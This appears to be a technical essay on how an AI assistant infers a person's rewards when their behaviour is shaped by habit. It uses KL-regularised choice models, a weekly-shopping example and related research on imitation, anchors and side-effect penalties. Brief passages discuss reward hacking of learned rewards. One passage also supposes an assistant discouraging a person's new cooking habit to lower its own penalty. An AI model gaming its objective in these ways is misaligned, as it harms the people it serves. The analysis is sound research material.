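# Should an AI assistant optimise a person's inferred reward alone, or keep the person's pull toward habit?

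## The human model and the two designs

Reward inference means working out what a person values from what they do. An AI assistant that shops, books travel or edits code for someone needs to know what that person wants, and few people could write that down in full. Observing their behaviour is easier, but it doesn't show their values clearly, because people do a great deal out of habit. They take the same route to work, buy the same brand or use the same supplier as last year, whether or not something better has come along.

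One response is to build habit into the model of the person. The modelled person weighs what is at stake but incurs a penalty for departing from their usual behaviour. An assistant that fits this model to someone's record gets an estimate of what they value, with the effect of habit removed. It can then pursue those values alone, or pursue them while also staying close to the person's usual behaviour. These two designs can behave very differently, even with the same data and the same model of the person.

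### From behaviour to reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns each action a number, which is higher for actions the person values more. The true reward reflects what the person values, and the inferred reward is the estimate from the assistant's model, which is all the assistant has to work with.

To infer a person's rewards from their actions, the assistant needs a choice model, a formula for how likely a person with given rewards would be to take each action. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out a general method in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The assistant treats behaviour as a choice from a set of options, calculates how probable that choice would be under each candidate reward function, and updates by Bayes' rule. The options can be implicit. If a person switches a robot off, they could have let it carry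 on, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. Everything the assistant learns about the person's rewards depends on the choice model, so it matters a lot whether that model includes habit.

### KL divergence

The model of habit needs a measure of how far a person has strayed from their usual behaviour. Call the usual behaviour the default policy, π0: the probabilities with which the person would act out of habit, before weighing what is at stake now. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of another policy π from it is

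KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π0(a) )

with the sum running over all actions.

Take a commuter who, out of habit, drives with probability 0.9 and cycles with probability 0.1. Suppose they start tossing a coin each morning instead. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51. Always driving gives a divergence of only 0.11, since the commuter nearly always drives anyway, while always cycling gives 2.30. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the coin-toss policy and the default in the formula gives 0.37. In the order written above, it is large when π gives high probability to an action that is rare under the default, and infinite if π ever uses an action that has zero probability under the default.

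### The person as a maximiser held near habit

The human model assumes that the person picks the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)·R(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where R is the reward and β, the human coefficient, sets how strongly habit holds the person. A penalty of this kind, added to an objective, is a regulariser.

The solution takes a few lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

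R(a) − β·ln( π(a) / π0(a) ) − β − λ = 0

The terms β and λ are the same for every action, so ln π(a) equals ln π0(a) + R(a)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

π_H(a) = π0(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(b)·exp(R(b)/β) over all actions b, and does nothing except make the probabilities add up to one. The penalty is strictly convex, so this is the only maximum.

Each action starts from its habitual probability, which reward then scales up or down. Suppose cycling is worth 2 to the commuter, driving is worth 0, and β is 1. The weights are 0.9 for driving and 0.1·exp(2), or 0.74, for cycling, so the commuter cycles on about 45% of mornings. This mixture is the best available policy under this objective, with a net value of 0.49. Always cycling earns a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 2.30, for a net value of −0.30, and keeping to the habitual probabilities nets 0.20.

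As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the person takes the action with the highest reward. At β = 0.5, the commuter cycles on 86% of mornings. As β grows very large, reward stops mattering and the person does whatever they usually do. At β = 10, the commuter cycles on 12% of mornings, barely above the habitual 10%. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) identifies the first limit with the perfectly rational consumer of economics textbooks and the second with pure habit. It also proves that penalising divergence from habit is equivalent to capping it at a fixed level, so β can represent limited attention as well as a penalty per unit of divergence.

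(Much of the literature writes the coefficient the other way up, as 1/β, so that a large β there means a more rational person. Here a large β always means behaviour close to habit.)

The rule also applies to tasks with many steps. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) uses it to train simulated robots, with a "default or habitual policy" as the reference. The solution has the same form, except that an action's long-run value, minus future penalties, replaces its immediate reward.

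### Where the model came from

The mathematics began in control theory. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, considered a system that moves between states at random when left alone. A controller can change the odds of each move, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new odds and the original ones. Todorov interpreted this as a penalty for making the system depart from its own way of behaving. The best controller multiplies each original probability by an exponential of how good the next state is, which is the rule above in another setting. Todorov chose this penalty to make the problem tractable. With it, an equation that is usually hard to solve exactly becomes linear after a change of variables.

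*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gave the formula a psychological reading. Its opening example is an antelope that would be eaten by a predator before it could compare every escape route. Deliberation uses up resources, so Ortega and Braun looked for a way to measure its cost. They assumed that the cost depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and ranks changes by how improbable they are. Only a logarithm satisfies all of these assumptions, and the KL penalty follows from it. The case for KL over other measures of distance therefore depends on the assumptions, and someone who rejects one of them, such as additivity, has no particular reason to expect the exponential form.

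*Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) gives a more concrete interpretation of the KL divergence. In its model, the decision-maker draws candidate actions from the default policy and accepts or rejects each one on its merits. The average number of draws is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. For the commuter who wants to end up cycling every day, the minimum is exp(2.30), or about ten draws, as expected when cycling comes to mind one time in ten. The default policy also adapts, more slowly, toward actions that do well across the situations the person usually meets. On that account, a habit is a reasonable summary of past experience but can still be a poor fit for today.

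Futrell (2020), in *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production*, applied a closely related rule to the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a printed colour word while the word itself interferes. Futrell's simulations reproduced some of the main patterns in the experimental findings. This is some evidence that the rule's general shape describes real people, though naming ink colours is very different from running a household.

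Researchers studying AI assistance now use the rule too. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model a user who accepts or rejects an assistant's suggested edits. The user's default leans further toward rejection the more an edit changes, because bigger changes are harder to check. They tested their planner on simulated users who followed the rule, so the results are evidence about how to plan for such users but don't show how closely real users match them.

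### How it differs from plain Boltzmann choice

Reward inference more commonly uses Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R(a)/β), with no default term. This is the same model with a uniform default, since π0 cancels when it gives every action equal probability. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes the Boltzmann chooser as an Ortega–Braun agent that starts out indifferent between its actions.

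The two models differ most obviously when reward has no influence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) states that a Boltzmann chooser with no rationality acts uniformly at random. A person with a default policy falls back on habit instead. This fits commuting better, since nearly everyone who stops paying attention to their commute keeps travelling the usual way.

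They also lead an assistant to different conclusions from the same record. Take the commuter who cycles on 45% of mornings, with β still at 1. An assistant using plain Boltzmann choice sees slightly more driving than cycling and infers that driving is worth about 0.2 more. An assistant that knows the 90/10 default sees the commuter cycling four and a half times as often as habit would predict, and infers that cycling is worth 2 more. The first assistant mistakes a habit for a preference because it assumes a uniform default. Cundy and Filan worry about a similar mistake with a traveller who chooses between walking and a taxi because those have worked before, and who never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. They would not want an assistant to conclude that this person likes sitting in taxis.

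However, the correction depends on having the right β and the right default policy. The record fixes reward differences only in units of β, so if β were 2, the same 45% would mean that cycling is worth 4 more. Nobody observes the default policy directly, so someone has to supply it.

Habit can also be modelled without a KL penalty. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a person who follows a habitual policy some of the time and makes a Boltzmann choice the rest of the time. If that split is fixed, some habitual behaviour remains however high the stakes. Under the KL model, a large enough reward always overcomes habit, provided the default policy gives the better action a nonzero probability. The difference matters for actions with extreme rewards and tiny default probabilities.

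### Two designs for the assistant

The standard model for the assistant's side of the problem is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one reward that only the person knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2014 and 2016 that used other names. Until recently, researchers had solved only toy versions, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10^400. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from which blocks the person places and breaks.

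In the game they define, the two players' joint score is the reward they collect, with no penalty for doing things in an unfamiliar way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) likewise measures a human–assistant pair by how far its total reward falls short of a benchmark based on the best pair of policies. So the usual formalism leans toward optimising reward alone, because the assistant's objective contains only reward, even though the person in the model may act from habit.

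The alternative is to give the assistant a penalty of its own. Having inferred R, it would choose its policy to maximise

expected R − α · KL(π ‖ π0)

where α is the assistant coefficient. Setting α to zero gives an assistant that optimises the inferred reward alone. Setting α equal to β carries the person's own regulariser over unchanged, and values in between hold the assistant to habit more loosely than the person.

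The disagreement is partly about what the pull of habit is. An assistant has good reason to respect it if it reflects an unstated preference, but little reason to copy it if it is only a limit on the person's attention. A KL term can also be useful for a reason unrelated to habit. Developers of language models often train them against a reward learned from human feedback, and they commonly add a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual rationale, which is that the learned reward was fitted to samples from that policy and so stays accurate nearby. The paper also notes that the penalty limits how much the model can learn. This penalty keeps the model close to its own earlier behaviour rather than to a person's habits, so the argument applies to an assistant only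 to the extent that the person's habits mark out the region where the inferred reward is reliable.

### A running example: the weekly shop

In this example, an assistant manages a household's weekly shopping. Each week it can take one of four actions, and it has inferred a reward for each action from the person's past choices. The human coefficient β is 1.

| Action | Default probability | Inferred reward |
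|---|---|---|
| Order the usual basket | 0.80 | 1 |
| Swap in cheaper substitutes | 0.19 | 2 |
| Try a new supplier | 0.0099 | 3 |
| Cancel everything for a binding annual contract | 0.0001 | 6 |

At a default probability of 0.0001, habit alone would lead the person to sign such a contract about once in 190 years of weekly shops. It would lead them to choose the new supplier roughly once in two years.

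Some of the inferred rewards have more evidence behind them than others. The person has ordered the usual basket many times, bought substitutes fairly often and occasionally tried a new supplier, so the 1, the 2 and the 3 are based on real choices, though the 3 is based on only a few. They have never cancelled everything for an annual contract. The assistant's reward model extrapolated the 6 from a pattern in their other choices, perhaps a liking for lower bills. The fact that they have never done it is weak evidence against the 6, because they would seldom take an action with so small a default probability even if they valued it that highly.

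## What an assistant does when it keeps the human's regulariser

Suppose the assistant keeps the person's default policy and also applies its own KL penalty, with coefficient α. For a single choice, we can then calculate the assistant's behaviour from the person's behaviour using a short formula that doesn't include the reward.

### The power identity

The modelled person chooses each action with probability π0(a)·exp(R(a)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of behaviour:

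R(a) = β · ln( π_H(a) / π0(a) ) + β · ln Z

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect any choice. The assistant solves the same problem with α in place of β, which makes its policy proportional to π0(a)·exp(R(a)/α). Substituting the expression for R gives

π_A(a) ∝ π0(a) · ( π_H(a) / π0(a) )^κ, with κ = β/α

where ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities then scaled to sum to one.

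The ratio in brackets is how many times more often the person takes an action than habit alone would predict. The commuter in the earlier example cycles 4.5 times as often as habit predicts and drives 0.61 times as often. With κ = 2, the assistant squares both ratios, multiplies them by the habitual 10% and 90%, and rescales the results to sum to 100%, so it chooses cycling on 86% of mornings. This matches the earlier figure for β = 0.5, as it should when α = 0.5.

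Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same inversion to train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. They wrote the reward as β·ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels, and they could train the model directly without fitting a separate reward model. An assistant uses the same equation for a different purpose, to infer the reward from the policy it observes.

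A year later, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived the power identity itself in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They wanted to try different KL coefficients without retraining a model for each one, and they proved that the ideal model for any positive coefficient is a blend of the starting model and one trained model, with κ setting the proportions.

### From habit to maximisation

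In the weekly shop, β is 1, so κ is simply 1/α. The table gives the probability that the assistant takes each action.

| Action | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual basket | 0.800 | 0.701 | 0.570 | 0.162 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Cheaper substitutes | 0.190 | 0.274 | 0.368 | 0.284 | 0.011 | 0 |
| New supplier | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0.012 | 0 |
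| Annual contract | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.445 | 0.974 | 1 |

At κ = 0 (an infinitely large α), the assistant acts purely out of habit. Between 0 and 1, its behaviour lies between habit and the modelled person's behaviour, which it reproduces exactly at κ = 1. Above 1, it exaggerates the ways the person departs from habit. The modelled person signs the contract about 106 times as often as habit predicts, and squaring that ratio more than offsets the contract's tiny default probability. The contract becomes the most likely single action once κ passes about 1.9. The new supplier's probability rises at first, then falls because the contract's advantage grows faster. Whether the household would be better off depends on whether the contract's inferred reward of 6 is right.

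As κ grows without limit, the assistant takes the action with the highest inferred reward, unless several actions tie. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards that are either 0 or 1, so many actions can tie for best. As the coefficient shrinks toward zero, the ideal policy drops every inferior action but keeps the default's proportions among the best ones. If two brands of coffee were equally good and habit favoured the first by three to one, the assistant would still buy them three to one. With α set to exactly zero, it would have no reason to prefer any particular mixture. So an assistant that optimises reward alone can behave differently from one with a very small penalty, but the difference doesn't change the inferred reward.

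Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tested a range of exponents on language models. They trained a teacher model on maths problems, rewarding correct answers, and then trained students, which were copies of the original model, to match various blends of the original and the teacher. The teacher corresponds to the person, and the original model to the default policy. With exponents between 0 and 1, the students' accuracy and answer length fell between those of the original model and the teacher. At 1 they closely matched the teacher. At 1.25 they beat it, averaging 48.0% on four sets of competition problems against the teacher's 46.0%, but at 1.5 training sometimes became unstable and scores fell. Going beyond the teacher can therefore improve results. However, the teacher differed from the original model because it had been rewarded for correct answers, so exaggerating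 that difference was useful. A person's departures from habit may have less to do with what they value.

### Keeping the regulariser in full gives imitation

In a single choice, an assistant that sets α equal to β to respect someone's habits just reproduces the person's own choice probabilities. If the person settles for the usual basket 57% of the time because looking for something better is tiring, the assistant will also order it 57% of the time, even if looking takes it no effort.

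The result extends beyond the power identity to penalties other than KL and to tasks with many steps. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a strictly convex regulariser leaves only one optimal policy. So if the person's behaviour is optimal for some reward and regulariser, an assistant that solves the same problem must behave the same way.

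Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had already proved a version of this for many-step tasks in which the regulariser rewards randomness, which amounts to assuming a uniform default. They inferred a reward from an expert's behaviour, without restricting its form, and optimised it with the same regulariser. The resulting policy had exactly the expert's occupancy measure, meaning that it took each action in each state as often as the expert did. They asked why one would infer a reward if the aim was to imitate, and developed a method that learns the policy directly.

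Their question has a reasonable answer when the assistant faces new situations. If prices change, the frequencies of the person's past choices are out of date, but an inferred reward for low bills can still predict what the person would do now. In the weekly shop, an assistant that copied the record would never sign the annual contract. The assistant at κ = 1 has about a 1.1% chance of signing each week, or roughly a two-in-three chance of signing at least once over two years, because it reproduces the model's prediction of the person, including the extrapolated 6.

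If an assistant is to improve on the person while keeping their default policy, the improvement has to come from somewhere else:

- A smaller α. The assistant departs from habit more readily than the person does.
- Better information. It may know that the usual shop has raised its prices, which changes the expected reward of each basket even if α equals β.
- More actions. It could compare hundreds of suppliers where the person would consider two.
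- Saved effort. Even an exact copy of someone's shopping is useful to them if they no longer have to do it.

The assistant can also do worse than the person when the two have different information. Suppose the commuter cycles on 45% of mornings, mostly dry ones. An assistant that can't see the weather could match the 45% and still send them out in the rain. Strict imitation therefore requires the same information as well as the same actions.

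An advantage of imitation (κ = 1) is that the default policy cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't matter if the assistant has the wrong one. Yang and colleagues note that the reference model can likewise be any model in ordinary distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher. At other values of κ, the default policy matters a great deal. If the contract's default probability were really 0.001 instead of 0.0001, and the person's behaviour stayed the same, an assistant at κ = 2 should sign the contract about 7% of the time rather than 45%.

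Experiments on this have had mixed results. In one setting, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026, *D2-OPD*) didn't have the model from which the teacher had been trained, so they used the student's starting point as the reference. Extrapolating with a fixed exponent then scored 33.8 on average, below the 38.9 for plain imitation. Yang and colleagues made a similar substitution and still saw gains, for example from 42.6% to 45.3% with one student model. Fang and colleagues report a single training run for each configuration, so I wouldn't put much weight on the disagreement.

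### Two anchors that sound alike

An anchor policy is the policy that the assistant is penalised for departing from. So far it has been the default policy, but a designer could instead use the person's observed behaviour, which is easier to measure. An instruction to stay close to the person's habits differs in strength from one to stay close to what the person does.

With the observed behaviour π_H as anchor and a coefficient α', the assistant's policy is proportional to π_H(a)·exp(R(a)/α'). Since π_H already contains a factor of exp(R(a)/β), this equals π0(a)·exp(R(a)/β + R(a)/α'), up to scaling. The design is therefore equivalent to anchoring to the default policy with a coefficient α given by

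1/α = 1/β + 1/α'

or, in terms of the exponent, κ = 1 + β/α'. The assistant counts the reward twice, once because the person has already acted on it and once on its own account.

In the weekly shop, an assistant anchored to the default policy with a coefficient of 1 signs the contract 1.1% of the time. Anchored to the observed behaviour with the same coefficient, it has κ = 2 and signs 44.5% of the time. The second design would need an infinitely large coefficient to match the first. Its policy can never fall between the default policy and the observed behaviour, because its κ is always at least 1. Yang and colleagues derive the same relation for language models, in which a reward weight of λ with the reference model as anchor is equivalent to a weight of λ − 1 with the teacher as anchor.

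Some working systems regularise toward observed behaviour. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a family of methods that plan for reward while penalising divergence from a policy imitated from human games. If the imitation is accurate and the human players fit the model, then even with a large piKL coefficient, the assistant pursues reward more strongly than the players it learned from. The formula applies directly to the version for the board game Diplomacy, with the other players' policies held fixed. The chess and Go programs used a search method that approximately penalises KL divergence in the opposite direction, so their coefficients don't convert in the same way.

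The assistant's anchor could also be a third policy, such as the habits of an average shopper. Fang and colleagues give the corresponding formula for language models, which multiplies a different model's probabilities by the ratio between a teacher's probabilities and those of its own starting point. With such an anchor, setting κ = 1 applies the person's departures from their own habits to that third policy, so it no longer reproduces the person's behaviour.

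### Choosing κ without knowing β

An assistant can optimise a person's rewards without knowing β, even though a record of behaviour determines those rewards only in units of β. The formula in the power identity contains only the default policy, the person's behaviour and κ. The designer can therefore decide how much further than the person the assistant should go without knowing how strongly habit influences the person.

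Setting α to a fixed number is riskier than fixing κ. Suppose the designer sets α to 0.5 for the commuter. An assistant that believes β is 1 cycles on 86% of mornings. One that believes β is 2 infers twice the reward difference from the same record, which raises κ from 2 to 4, and it cycles on 99.7% of mornings. With κ fixed at 2, the assistant would cycle on 86% of mornings whichever value of β it believed.

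However, β matters again when the assistant has to weigh the inferred reward against something measured on another scale, such as a delivery fee or another family member's preferences. Fixing κ also leaves open which value would be good for the person.

### Sequences with chance events

Most tasks involve a series of choices, where the power identity needs more care. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that without discounting, the KL penalties at each step add up to the KL divergence between whole sequences. If nothing happens by chance, a person choosing step by step in effect makes one choice among complete plans, and the identity holds for those plans.

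The result doesn't generally hold for each step separately. Text generation is an example, since the only randomness in a language model's answer comes from the model's own choices. Liu and colleagues found the exact blend impractical to compute because it requires a sum over every possible answer, so they applied the exponent one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They describe this as an approximation, though their realigned models behaved very similarly to models retrained from scratch.

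Chance events cause a deeper problem. The value of an early action depends on what the agent expects to do later, and this depends on its coefficient. In the many-step solution that Tirumala and colleagues give, the value of reaching a state is

V = α · ln Σ π0(a) · exp(Q(a)/α)

where Q(a) is the long-run value of taking action a there. The person's version has β in place of α, so the person and the assistant can disagree about the value of a state even if they agree on every reward.

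Suppose the household can shop at the supermarket, which is worth 1, or at a street market, and habit alone would lead them to choose each equally often. Half the time, the market has nothing of interest, and going there is worth 0. The other half, it has an unfamiliar food worth 4. Habit alone would lead the person to buy this food 10% of the time, and leaving without it is worth 0. Let β be 1 and α be 0.5, so that κ is 2.

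For the person, finding the food in stock has a value of ln(0.9 + 0.1·exp(4)), or 1.85. The market has stock only half the time, so going there is worth 0.93, slightly less than the supermarket, and the person chooses it 48% of the time. Applying the power identity to this first choice would wrongly predict that the assistant goes to the market less often than the person, 46% of the time. The assistant actually goes more often, 70% of the time, because it finds it easier to buy unfamiliar food once it is there. With its own coefficient, finding the food in stock has a value of 2.85, which makes the trip worth 1.43.

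Applying the identity to whole sequences doesn't help either. It would raise the probability of every sequence in which the person buys the food, which would require the market to have stock on about 88% of visits. The assistant can choose where to shop, but it can't control whether the market has stock.

An assistant can still extrapolate correctly if it plans ahead. Brown and colleagues invert the many-step solution and find that the log-ratio of the two policies, times the coefficient, equals the long-run value of an action minus the value of the current state. For the person, β·ln(π_H/π0) therefore equals the reward for the step, plus the expected value of the next state (discounted if later rewards are), minus the value of the current state. When this expression is averaged over chance and summed along a sequence, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total reward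 minus a constant set by the starting point. The assistant can therefore use the log-ratio as its reward at each step and plan with its own coefficient. In the market example, this gives the correct 70%. The choice still depends only on κ, so the assistant doesn't need to know β.

At κ = 1 none of this is necessary, because the person and the assistant assign the same value to every state and imitation remains exact. For any other κ, the assistant needs to know how the world responds to its actions, and the cancellation works only while the world responds as it did when the person was acting. If the market started to have stock every day, the person's old log-ratios would still reflect the days when it had none, and the assistant would need an estimate of the reward itself.

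## Whose habits, and over which actions

A designer who decides to keep the human's default still has to choose whose habits to use and which actions those habits cover. These choices can matter as much as the size of α.

### Four candidates for the default

The most obvious candidate is the person's own habits. In the weekly shop, these give the annual contract a default probability of 0.0001. Personal habits capture quirks nobody else shares, but the record of them is short and contains nothing about situations the person has never faced.

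There is far more data on a whole population's habits than on one person's, but using the population's habits can make the assistant act very differently. Suppose annual contracts are popular locally and make up 1% of weekly shopping decisions, with the usual basket's share lowered to make room. With the same inferred rewards and α at 1, the assistant signs the contract 52% of the time instead of 1.1%. When α was halved and the person's own default was kept, it signed only 44.5% of the time.

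An assistant can lose a person's preferences altogether if it uses the person's own habits to infer their rewards but the population's habits to choose actions. For example, someone might buy meat in 1% of weeks while households in the population buy it in 80%. If the assistant treats the 1% as the person's habit, it infers that they don't mind either way, because habit already explains what they do. If it then acts under a penalty for leaving the population's habits, it buys them meat in 80% of weeks.

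The default could instead be based on the assistant's role. A good human household manager calls several suppliers and asks before signing anything binding, though few people do this when shopping for themselves. This default suits the job, but there is less data on it, and human assistants' habits partly reflect limits, such as working hours, that software doesn't have. A simpler default is to hand every decision back to the person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's related proposal to judge an agent against the expected performance of one that always delegates to the human. Kosoy uses delegation as a standard for results, but a designer could also penalise departures from it, so that the assistant acts alone only when the gain is large enough.

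The remaining candidate is the person's average behaviour across all their goals, as it would look to someone who didn't know the current goal. It provides a general method for deciding what counts as a habit.

### Hiding the current goal

In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) studied agents that learn by trial and error and incur a KL penalty for departing from a default policy. The researchers trained the default on the agent's own behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. A default with enough information can become a copy of the agent, and the penalty then has no effect. To prevent this, they gave the default only part of the agent's information. For a simulated walking robot, the default might depend on the robot's joint angles but not on its destination.

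Under this restriction, the best default is the agent's average behaviour across all situations that look the same without the hidden information, weighted by how often each occurs.

If we apply this recipe to a person, what counts as habit depends on what the designer hides from the default. Suppose someone's vegetarian sister visits one week in four, and the person buys meat in 10% of those weeks and 90% of the others. A default that ignores her visits buys meat 70% of the time, since 0.25·0.1 + 0.75·0.9 = 0.7. Skipping meat when she visits then departs from habit, so the assistant infers that in those weeks skipping meat is worth about 3.0β more than buying it. A default that takes her visits into account matches how often the person buys meat in both kinds of week. There is then no departure from habit to learn from, so the assistant infers that the person is indifferent between buying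 meat and skipping it.

Galashov and colleagues also relate the penalty to a limit on how much an agent's actions can depend on the hidden information. A designer who hides the sister's visits in effect penalises the assistant for taking them into account.

The recipe has another drawback, which didn't arise for Galashov and colleagues because they weren't inferring anyone's rewards. Anything the person values regardless of their current goal becomes part of the default. If someone buys coffee in 95% of weeks, whoever is visiting, the default gives coffee a probability of 95%, and the assistant infers no preference for it. An assistant that keeps the penalty still buys coffee 95% of the time, but one that optimises the inferred reward alone has no reason to buy it. A designer who uses this default therefore has to keep the penalty or find another way to learn the person's steady tastes.

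In the experiments, humanoid and four-legged robots learned considerably faster in tasks with infrequent rewards when the default was limited to information about the state of the robot's body. Simpler bodies or more frequent rewards led to little or no gain. When a four-legged robot ran between targets, its divergence from the default stayed low on the way and jumped near each target, where it had to stop and turn. An assistant with this kind of default would probably also face its largest penalties when the person's current goal calls for something unusual. These results concern how fast agents learn, so we can't infer from them which information to hide when modelling a person.

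### Actions that no human takes

All four candidates have a problem when the assistant can do things that people can't. Suppose it can send a thousand price queries to suppliers at once. No human does this, so its default probability is zero and the penalty for doing it is infinite. With any positive α, the assistant will never send the queries, however useful they would be. The designer could assign a small probability by hand, but the assistant's behaviour would then depend on an arbitrary number, since no record of human behaviour would show which value is right. Always sending the queries incurs a penalty of 13.8α if the default probability is one in a million, and 20.7α if it is one in a billion.

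One repair is to define the default over outcomes. The designer lists what matters about a weekly shop, such as what arrives and what it costs, and penalises the assistant only if those outcomes depart from their usual distribution. The queries then incur no penalty if they lead to the usual basket at the usual price. However, the list has to be complete. If it omits privacy, the assistant can tell a thousand suppliers about the household's diet without penalty.

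Tirumala and colleagues developed a related method for robots that first make an abstract choice and then turn it into movements. In one version, the agent and the default share the part that produces the movements, so the penalty applies only to the abstract choices. They also hid the details of the robot's body from the part that makes those choices, so that they could reuse that part with a different body. For a household, the abstract choice might be to feed four people for about £100. A person and an assistant can both make that choice, even if they carry it out very differently.

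The default could also cover the person's own later behaviour. The assistant would incur a penalty if the person cooked, shopped or saw friends differently after its help. This would detect some effects that a shopping record would not show, such as a person gradually losing the ability to manage without the assistant. But it would also penalise good changes and give the assistant a reason to steer people back to their old routines. If someone took up cooking after years of ready meals, the assistant could reduce its penalty by discouraging them.

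A fourth repair is to define the default over the states the household passes through, which changes what the penalty measures.

### Unusual actions and unusual situations

The KL penalties so far are action-level, meaning that they compare the probabilities of actions at each step. A state-level penalty compares how often two policies lead to each situation. It uses the occupancy measure, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define as

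μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

The term 1{…} is 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1.

An assistant with new actions needs a version that counts only states, because the thousand queries would still have a frequency of zero in the person's record of states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this version too, but only if the reward doesn't depend on the actions themselves. So the guarantee doesn't cover someone who cares how the assistant does the shopping as well as what arrives.

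The two kinds of penalty are the same for a single choice but can differ enormously over many steps. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a controller gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin than usual because its reward includes the cost of insulin. The controller's actions stay close to normal, but the patient's glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

The same could happen to someone's social life. Suppose an assistant answers a person's invitations, and their closeness to friends is on a scale from 0 to 20. Each acceptance raises it one level and each refusal lowers it one, except at the ends of the scale. Out of habit, the person would accept half the invitations and, in the long run, spend equal time at all 21 levels. If the assistant accepts 45%, the divergence from habit is only 0.005 per invitation, about a twentieth of the commuter's divergence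 from always driving. But the person would then spend 64% of their time in the bottom five levels, up from 24%. The divergence between the two distributions over levels is 0.51, about a hundred times the divergence per invitation.

The thousand queries are the opposite case. They are as unusual as an action can be, but the state-level penalty is zero if the household ends up with the same food, money and privacy as usual.

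So a state-level penalty better tracks what happens to the person in both cases, and Laidlaw and colleagues report better results with it in their simulations. But it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the assistant accepted 55% of invitations and the person grew closer to their friends, the divergence would again be 0.51. A designer may not be able to fix this by adjusting the coefficient, since *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) often found no coefficient that favoured real improvements over both the original policy and one that exploited a faulty reward.

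### Keeping options open

Research on side effects offers ways to protect a person's situation without referring to habit. These methods penalise an agent for unnecessary changes to the world, so they need a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) reviews the usual choices. Using the world's starting state can penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as a rise in food prices. Using a world in which the agent had never acted avoids this but can cause other problems, so the paper uses what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step.

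*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) examines what problem penalties for side effects solve. In its assistance game, the assistant starts with a range of possible rewards and learns nothing more until a random time, when the person reveals the true reward in full. The paper proves that the value of the assistant's policy has two parts. The first is the reward it collects before that time, judged by the average of the possible rewards. The second is its power at that time, meaning how well it could do on average across the possible rewards if it then learned which was true. The assistant should therefore do what looks best on average while keeping its ability to pursue other goals.

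Take the annual contract again, with the usual basket as the only alternative. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the contract is worth 6 a week and a 40% chance that it is worth −4, for an average of 2. The usual basket is worth 1, and the person will say what they think of the contract after a week. Over 52 weeks:

- Signing a binding contract now is worth 104 on average.
- Ordering the usual basket for a week, then signing only if the person wants the contract, is worth 1 + 51·(0.6·6 + 0.4·1), or 205.
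- Signing now is worth 206 if the household can cancel after a week.

The assistant should wait if the contract is binding and sign if it isn't, even though signing is equally unusual in both cases. A sensible person would seem more likely to worry about whether the contract is binding than about its default probability. But waiting is only right if the person eventually speaks up. If they never did, the binding contract would be worth 104 against 52 for the usual basket, and the assistant should sign it. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant expecting to wait forever can do no better than maximise the average reward.

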